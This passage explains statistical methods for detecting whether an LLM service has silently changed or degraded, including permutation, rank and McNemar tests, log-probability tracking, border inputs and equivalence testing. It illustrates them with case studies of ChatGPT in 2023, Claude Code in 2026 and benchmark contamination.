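She would have missed the fault about 45 per cent of the time. She would have needed 373 requests for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, but only 18 in the worst hour.

It also takes more requests to detect the fault than to encounter it. Suppose Claude normally fails 10 per cent of her questions, and a misrouted request fails half the time. If the fault misroutes 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall failure rate rises from 10 to 10.32 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, she would need about 140,000 requests from before the fault began and another 140,000 from after. If it misrouted 16 per cent of requests, the failure rate would be 16.4 per cent, and she would need only about 440 from each period.

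These figures assume that requests are independent, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. If the tester sends ten conversations of ten requests each, and each conversation stays on the server it first reaches, she has only ten chances to find the fault and misses it 92 per cent of the time. If one conversation lands on a wrong server, she sees ten affected requests in 100 and may conclude that the fault is twelve times as common as it is. She should start a new conversation for every trial and spread the trials over different times. If the routing also depends on the account, separate conversations from one account are still dependent, so she should use several accounts as well.

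The amount of misrouting also depended on which cloud service carried the request. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected fewer than 4 requests in a million on Google's. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, and that conclusion would have been correct for Google's service.

The two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The other involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

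Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even though it had the weights, the servers and the logs. It acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, where they might catch a routing fault.

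### Testing whether P = Q

The null hypothesis of a *two-sample test* is P = Q. The tester collects a sample of outputs from each system, calculates how different the samples are, and estimates how often a difference at least that large would arise if the systems were the same. One sample might come from last month's service or from a trusted copy of an open model that a provider claims to run.

A *permutation test* checks for a change between trials without assuming much about the outputs. If nothing has changed, the outputs' "Monday" and "Thursday" labels are interchangeable. The tester pools the outputs, shuffles the labels many times and recalculates the difference between the two groups each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

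The methods differ mainly in how they measure the difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of whole replies:

1. Choose 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from both systems, at a temperature of 1 and up to 50 tokens long.
2. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the *kernel*, a measure of how similar two replies are.
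3. Average the kernel over pairs within the first sample, over pairs within the second, and over pairs with one reply from each.
4. Calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD: (average within the first) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average between them).
5. Shuffle the labels to get a p-value.

Suppose two replies from the same sample agree at 12 positions on average, but two replies from different samples agree at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the systems are the same, replies should agree as often between samples as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero.

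The kernel determines which level of sameness the method tests. If it records only whether each answer is correct, the method tests for a change in accuracy. A kernel that counts matching tokens also detects changes in wording, although two different distributions can still have an MMD of zero.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had altered in known ways. Some alterations *quantised* the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits to save memory and money. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the median power was 77.4 per cent. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It almost always told unrelated models apart, but it distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B only 76 per cent of the time.

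"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. It accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as genuine, so an endpoint could not fail just for using one rather than the other. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were, but this doesn't prove that Perplexity had substituted another model.

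In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need only one reply per prompt from the service, but they also need a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they collect one reply from the service and 100 from the copy, then score all 101 replies by how unlikely their tokens are under the copy. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the copy's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely.

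Next they work out where the service's reply falls among the copy's replies. If 83 of the copy's replies score lower and 4 tie with it, the service's reply gets a rank of between 0.83 and 0.87, with the exact value chosen at random. If both systems are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service tends to pick less likely tokens, too many ranks will be close to 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the unevenness. With n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, its statistic is

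ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The tester rejects P = Q if ω² exceeds its 95th percentile for evenly spread ranks. The method works with ordinary user questions, each asked only once, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test and route it to the genuine model.

Chauvin and colleagues' *log-probability tracking* doesn't use the text at all. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, records the log probabilities and repeats this several times. She does the same later and calculates

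S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 before, and −0.56, −1.08 and −2.90 after. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0, so their mean, S, is 0.06. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.004. If a token is missing from one response, the tester uses the lowest log-probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.

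One letter is enough because training usually changes weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its answers to nearly everything. Log probabilities also show these shifts directly, whereas a tester who sees only the text would need thousands of samples to notice a token's probability rising from 30 to 31 per cent.

### What log-probability tracking found

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured each method's accuracy by its *AUC*, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison with an unaltered one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

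| Method | AUC (95 per cent interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap a great deal, so tracking's advantage is clearer in cost than in overall accuracy. Tracking was also more sensitive to very small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of 1 weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions could do so only when 1 in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were. Tracking could often detect a single step of further training. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of further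 training that uses few resources and changes the weights very little.

In the field study of 189 endpoints, the team compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year across all 189. Of these changes, 34 were in open models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. Nebius AI, one of the providers that declined to give details, said it makes changes regularly.

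The rule of 12 standard deviations is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but its false alarm rate is unknown. The absence of flags at OpenAI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team observed OpenAI's endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years. If flagged changes occur at random at a steady rate, seeing none in that time is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year, half the average for the whole sample.

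### Cheaper tests in 2026

Log-probability tracking works only if the provider returns log probabilities. Of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23 per cent did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

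The temperature formula explains why border inputs are so sensitive. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the odds in its favour at temperature T are exp(d/T) to 1. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the model puts one ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises only from 50 to 50.2 per cent, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its odds rise to about 22,000 to 1. An ordinary prompt wouldn't reveal the change at such a low temperature, because a token that leads by 3 will still be chosen every time if its lead falls to 2.99.

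To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and unintended randomness make these inputs common enough to find on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints in the study, even though exact ties between answers ought to be rare. She then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. Later she sends each one three times and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. If the model is unchanged and both answers are equally likely, each border input will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, and all five will do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

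This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a set of altered models like the one in the earlier study, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only text scored 0.61 at that price. The team then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: on 29 January it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Only one of the eight changes was confirmed, but the study of 37 suspected changes had no confirmations.

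*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for *relays*, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. The auditor asks for five simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, because models have different favourites. She sends each question 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official service. She then combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, which helps if the relay recognises some of the questions and sends them to the genuine model.

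The team estimated that an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for four models. The audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each model, averaged over honest relays and 15 possible substitutes. This is an easier problem than the one border inputs address, since most of the substitutes came from other model families. Miao and colleagues also stress that they test an endpoint's behaviour and not its weights. A relay that supplied the right model with a different system prompt or settings could fail the audit.

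### Where the tests go wrong

Quantisation cuts costs, so it is the change a provider has most reason to make quietly. Its mildest forms are hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of quantised replies mixed with genuine ones from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. The rank test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 0.049, about what a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would score if it detected nothing. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with an average power of 0.86 or more.

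Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Model equality testing had less than 20 per cent power against quantisation in the smaller models they tried. In larger models, its power fell to about the false alarm rate when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantised version. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and replies of up to 50 tokens, as Gao and colleagues did, so a published power of 77.4 per cent evidently doesn't apply to every model. A tester who needs to rule out quantisation should first measure the test's power on a quantised copy of the model in question.

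Karvonen and colleagues get much higher power by removing the intended randomness from sampling. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*. If the provider and the tester use the same seed and the same model, they should draw almost the same tokens. In practice, over 98 per cent matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, so an outsider can't use this method to check Claude or GPT-6.

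The tests can also reject P = Q when the model has not changed. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral on a commercial service with their own copy, and Gao and colleagues' test rejected equality every time. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position, so the replies no longer matched. When the team restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent. The rank test had rejected only 19 per cent of the time even before that fix. Cai and colleagues warn that different inference software can distort model equality testing in a similar way.

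Strictly speaking, these rejections are correct, because the null hypothesis was that the output distributions were equal, and they weren't. But they don't show that the weights were different. A tester who cares only about the weights can widen the null hypothesis by collecting reference samples from several acceptable combinations of hardware and software, and rejecting only if the service differs from all of them. This lowers the test's power. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two kinds of Nvidia chip as normal for one Qwen model, a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect.

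Hourly sampling can also miss rare faults. Anthropic's fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests. At that rate, a day's window of 24 independent hourly requests has an 82 per cent chance of including no affected requests. A test that examines only the first token would miss a change that makes long answers end sooner.

Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An auditor who tests 189 endpoints every hour runs 4,536 tests a day. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, she can expect about 227 false alarms a day even if no provider changes anything. Over four months that would be more than 27,000, compared with the 37 changes Chauvin and colleagues flagged under a much stricter rule.

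The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5 per cent, the auditor would reject only when a p-value was below 0.05/4,536, or about 0.000011. She would need more than 90,000 shuffles per test to measure a p-value that small, and she would miss many modest changes. The correction also covers only one day, so the chance of a false alarm grows the longer she continues. Sequential monitoring methods address this problem.

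### A detected change may not affect performance

A sensitive test can detect changes that make no difference to anyone. On one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same. They suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Their method can also detect a single step of further training, which may have no noticeable effect on the answers.

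Gao and colleagues tested how well their distance measure predicted differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Distance accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.392). In some pairs, the systems' texts were far apart but their accuracies were close, often because both systems solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems. In one such pair, one system wrote plausible but incorrect code and the other wrote "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

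Quantised models often score about as well as the originals. Cai and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B answered 78.2 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that its 8-bit version answered 77.8 per cent. But on a set of mathematics problems, quantising Llama-3 8B lowered its score from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent. A provider that quantised either model would change its output distribution, but the change would matter much only to customers using the smaller model for mathematics.

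The phishing tester should therefore treat a rejection of P = Q as a reason to stop pooling trials and examine the compliance rate. In the earlier example, the provider switched versions halfway through, and she counted 1 compliant reply in the first 250 trials and 11 in the next 250. If the 12 compliant replies had fallen at random among the 500 trials, a split at least that uneven would have occurred only about 6 times in 1,000. This calculation, Fisher's exact test, gives direct evidence of a change in the behaviour she cares about, provided she chose the halfway point before she saw the results. It needs no log probabilities or copy of the model. But with so few compliant replies its power is low, and she would probably have missed a rise from 1 to 3 per cent.

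## Testing whether a model has become better or worse

A test of output distributions can show that a system has changed without showing whether it has improved. To find that out, the tester has to score the system's answers to a set of tasks and compare the scores with earlier ones. In two public disputes, one about ChatGPT in 2023 and one about Claude Code in 2026, people drew the wrong conclusions from such comparisons.

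### ChatGPT in 2023

By the summer of 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. They sent the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June.

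All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100 per cent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. They argued that neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. Given 19,997, the March version listed the possible divisors and then stated that none of them worked, without dividing by any. In their view, the update had changed how GPT-4 guessed, and nothing in the original paper showed that it had lost an ability.

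Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On the enlarged test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, close to chance. To reach 84 per cent, the March version must have recognised at least 340 of the 500 composites, so it can't have labelled nearly every number prime.

Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30. On an equal mix of primes and composites, a model that called a number composite if it was even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84 per cent with the first set of composites and 50 per cent with the second. GPT-4's score in March is therefore no evidence that it did anything cleverer, though this doesn't prove that it worked that way.

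Another of Chen and colleagues' tests gives better evidence of what changed. They asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" lay in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent in March to 35.2 per cent in June. Without that prompt, its accuracy was 27.0 per cent in March and 32.0 per cent in June. The average reply to the step-by-step prompt had shrunk from about 2,160 characters to 10. The June version had stopped writing out its working when asked to, but it was no worse than the March version when neither was asked.

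To test coding, the team gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted the replies unedited. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the site's tests fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. But the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the site could not run. When the team removed the text that wasn't code, the result reversed, and the pass rate rose from 52 to 70 per cent. This improvement is uncertain because the team used only 50 problems. If the two sets of replies were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

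Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do, from its *behaviour*, how it responds to a particular prompt. They expected updates to alter behaviour far more than capability, because developers rarely repeat the expensive first stage of training and often repeat the cheap later stages. This expectation was more reliable in 2023 than it is now, because developers now put much more effort into the later stages, partly to improve reasoning. The distinction still holds. The fall from 52 to 10 per cent was real for a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, but someone who asked whether GPT-4 could still program should have removed the formatting marks first. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

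### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 many developers complained that Claude Code had begun to ignore instructions, take bad shortcuts and make more mistakes on complicated work. The best-known evidence was an analysis of 6,852 session logs, which benvanik (2026) posted on GitHub as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the analysis, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in early February and only 2.0 by mid-March. The median length of its reasoning had apparently fallen by two thirds before the end of February.

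Logs of ordinary work make a poor comparison, because the work changes too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March it was five to ten or more across ten projects, and the number of requests rose from about 1,500 to about 119,000. Reads per edit fell most steeply, from 21.8 to 6.3, between the first two weeks of the supposedly good period, before any change that Anthropic has acknowledged, so the ratio evidently depends heavily on the job. A script for catching evasive phrases fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but somebody had written it because those phrases had become a nuisance. The 6,852 files all come from one group of projects whose workload changed once, so they are far from being 6,852 independent observations.

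On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent and that the model had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. VentureBeat describes the post as one of the main supports for the public case against Anthropic. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports his finding that the score on the 6 shared tasks had gone from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent, mostly because of a single fabrication. Most of the drop therefore reflected the 24 new tasks, and nobody had repeated the runs.

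Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, responded to the log analysis on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He explained that Anthropic had started to hide Claude's reasoning from users, which changed the stored logs but not the reasoning itself. He also named two real changes: Claude Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to reason since 9 February, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium in early March. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

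On 23 April the company published a different account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Where it did damage |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions that kept the default |
| Bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for more than an hour |
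| Instruction in the system prompt to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Coding work |

Anthropic maintains that its API was unaffected. If so, Claude Code got worse as a service, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not get worse as a model version, since its weights had not changed, and a test through the API would not have detected the problem.

The three changes may not explain the whole decline. The log analysis dated its start to mid-February, weeks before the first change. In another post, Cherny examined five bad sessions run entirely at high effort and found that Claude had invented facts on exactly the turns where it skipped reasoning altogether. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim in the log analysis. Axios's *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility that some of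 the perceived decline was *habituation*, in which people expect more of a tool and notice more of its faults as they get used to it.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations found nothing

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The reasons differed for each change.

The company's tests did detect that lower effort made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, and it judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, because the company had underestimated how much a small loss in quality mattered to them.

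The bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, so an evaluation that starts a fresh session for each task does not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from employees, who often used different builds from the public one. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic had tested the instruction about short replies for several weeks and seen no regression. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation then showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

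Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or a confidence interval for that drop. It also ran several evaluations and reported the one whose score fell, which makes a false alarm more likely. But the same drop in two models is harder to attribute to chance, and since removing one instruction had little downside, the company was probably right not to wait for better evidence. An outsider who wanted to prove that the instruction did harm would need more evidence than this.

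### Pairing the tasks

A better comparison gives both versions the same tasks, runs them during the same period and scores them task by task. BridgeMind did not give both versions the same tasks. Neither did the log analysis, which also could not compare them over the same period because the user had no old version of Claude Code running alongside the new one.

Running both versions together matters because other things change between March and June. The provider may alter its servers, the tester may update her grading software, and a website that some of the tasks depend on may go offline. If she mixes runs of the two versions in random order, these changes affect both about equally.

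Scoring task by task greatly reduces the number of tasks she needs. Suppose the old version solves 60 per cent of a very large pool and the new one solves 57 per cent. If she gives each version its own random sample, the number of tasks needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and the 0.84 sets a power of 80 per cent. With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.57 and d = 0.03, this comes to about 4,200 tasks per version.

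Most of the noise in that comparison comes from the luck of which tasks each version gets. With shared tasks, a hard one is hard for both versions, and a task they both fail tells her nothing about the difference. Only the tasks with different outcomes matter. If f is the share of such tasks, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²

She needs about 870 tasks if the versions differ on 10 per cent of them and about 2,600 if they differ on 30 per cent, so the saving is larger when the versions are more alike.

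*McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses exactly those tasks. Suppose she runs both versions on 1,000 tasks and gets these counts:

| | New version solves it | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves it | 535 | 65 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 365 |

The old version solved 600 tasks and the new one 570. Their results differed on 100 tasks, and the old version solved 65 of these. If the versions were equally good, each of the 100 would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of 65 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.0018. Doubling it, to allow for a change in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.0035.

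If she had ignored the pairing and compared 600 in 1,000 with 570 in 1,000 as if the two scores came from different tasks, the p-value would have been about 0.17. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would have run from a gain of 1.3 percentage points to a loss of 7.3, whereas with pairing it runs from a loss of 1.0 to a loss of 4.9.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply McNemar's test to models that engineers have altered to run faster. They use the one-sided probability because they want to detect only deterioration. One alteration to Llama-3.1 8B lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across several benchmarks. The p-value was 0.000017, although many engineers would dismiss so small a drop as noise.

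Kübler and colleagues' analysis also suggests that a tester who only wants to detect a decline can save money by dropping tasks whose outcome is unlikely to change, since these add no information. The researchers removed almost half the questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and still kept most of the questions whose outcomes changed. The tester should choose which tasks to drop before she sees the new version's answers, and she can't report the score on the remaining tasks as the model's accuracy on the full benchmark.

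### Repeated answers and related tasks

Some outcomes change between runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers to 27 per cent of a set of opinion questions differed between March and June. When they ran each snapshot twice, the answers differed on 2.8 per cent of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0 per cent for the June one, so chance explains only a small part of the 27 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

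A tester can routinely compare the old version with itself, a check often called a *null test*. If she finds a significant difference much more than 5 per cent of the time, her method is faulty. She can also include a *positive control*, a system she knows is worse, such as the same version at lower reasoning effort. If her tasks don't detect that decline, they probably won't detect another of the same size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier method that used both checks.

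Asking each version every question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four answers cut it by half. Extra answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this can change the average score and even increase the variation between questions.

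Tasks can also be related. A benchmark may ask ten questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. A *clustered standard error* allows for this. The tester takes the difference between the two versions' scores on each task and subtracts the average difference. She then adds up the results within each cluster and calculates

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (cluster total)²)

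where n is the number of tasks. If the tasks in a cluster tend to change together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

When Miller applied a similar correction to the scores of Anthropic's models, the standard error became 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It became 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same math questions in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

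Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the McNemar example came from 100 software projects, ten from each, and the changes within a project had a correlation of 0.2. The standard error would then grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7, and the p-value for the three-point fall would rise from under 0.01 to about 0.07. The simple form of McNemar's test assumes independent tasks, so it would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

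### When "no significant difference" means "no change"

A developer can't show that an update did no harm just by testing for a difference and finding none. A small enough test will almost never find a difference, even if the update made the model worse.

Suppose the old and new versions each solve 60 of the same 100 tasks, including five that the other version fails. The measured difference is zero and the p-value is 1, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 6. The update could therefore have caused a fall about twice as large as the three-point fall in the earlier example.

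The same problem affects the weeks of tests in which Anthropic found "no regressions" from the instruction about short replies. If an evaluation has 500 independent tasks, 10 per cent of them change outcome, and the true fall is three percentage points, a paired test would miss the fall about 44 per cent of the time and an unpaired test about 84 per cent. Anthropic has not published the size of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how much reassurance the results should have given.

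To show that an update did no harm, the developer has to make harm the null hypothesis. She first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference she is prepared to call unimportant. In a *non-inferiority test*, the null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least that margin, and rejecting it supports the claim that any loss is smaller than the margin.

Suppose an evaluator sets a margin of 2 points and tests both versions on the same 1,000 tasks. The old version solves 600 and the new one 598, with 51 tasks solved only by the old version and 49 only by the new one. The measured loss is 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.0. If the true loss were 2 points, a measured loss of 0.2 points or less would be at least 1.8 standard errors too low, which happens about 3.6 per cent of the time. She therefore rejects the null hypothesis that the new version is at least 2 points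 worse, at the 5 per cent level, and can report that it is less than 2 points worse.

An *equivalence test* also rules out an improvement larger than the margin. She runs the same test in the other direction and requires both results to be significant. She can do this by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Here it runs from a gain of about 1.4 points to a loss of about 1.8, so the versions pass.

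She was a little lucky to pass the non-inferiority test. Even if the two versions were equally good, 1,000 tasks would give her only a 64 per cent chance of passing, and she would need about 1,550 for an 80 per cent chance. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple that number. A developer who wants to make a strong claim about stability therefore needs a large test, whereas one who only looks for a significant difference has an incentive to run a small test, because it is less likely to find one.

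A version can be significantly worse than the previous one and still pass a test that allows a small loss. With 20,000 tasks, a loss of half a point would be statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the loss would end below 1 point. If the margin was 2 points, both results are correct, because the version got worse by less than the amount chosen as large enough to matter.

The result then depends on the margin, which statistics can't determine. Anthropic made the mistake of accepting a slight loss in exchange for speed when it changed reasoning effort, and that change would have passed a formal test with a generous margin. As with any cut-off, the developer should publish the margin before the test and justify it by what users would notice or how much an error would harm them.

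### When the test changes

A score can also change because the method of measurement has changed. METR, a research organisation in California, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 137 minutes. In January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, it raised the estimate to 214 minutes after revising its set of tasks. The new figure is 56 per cent higher, although GPT-5 had not improved. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20 per cent.

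METR also published new estimates for old models, so readers could compare all the models on one scale. Someone who compared an old model's 2025 figure with a new model's 2026 figure would have mistaken part of the effect of the revision for progress. Any change to the tasks, harness, grading software or time limit can cause the same mistake. A tester who has to change one of these should measure both versions again with the new setup. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, she can only regrade its stored answers.

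A benchmark can also stop measuring the same thing even though its tasks stay the same, because a later model may have seen them in training. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, and developers long used it to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model could pass a faulty check by reproducing the original programmer's solution from memory, even if a correct solution it worked out itself would fail.

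Suppose the old and new versions can each solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, but a fifth of the test tasks were in the new version's training data and it solves 95 per cent of those. The new version will score 67 per cent, and the seven-point gain would almost certainly be significant in a paired test on 1,000 tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong conclusion, that the new version is better at unfamiliar tasks. Testers can avoid this by using private tasks or tasks written after both versions finished training. Chen and colleagues chose the newest LeetCode problems they could find for this reason.

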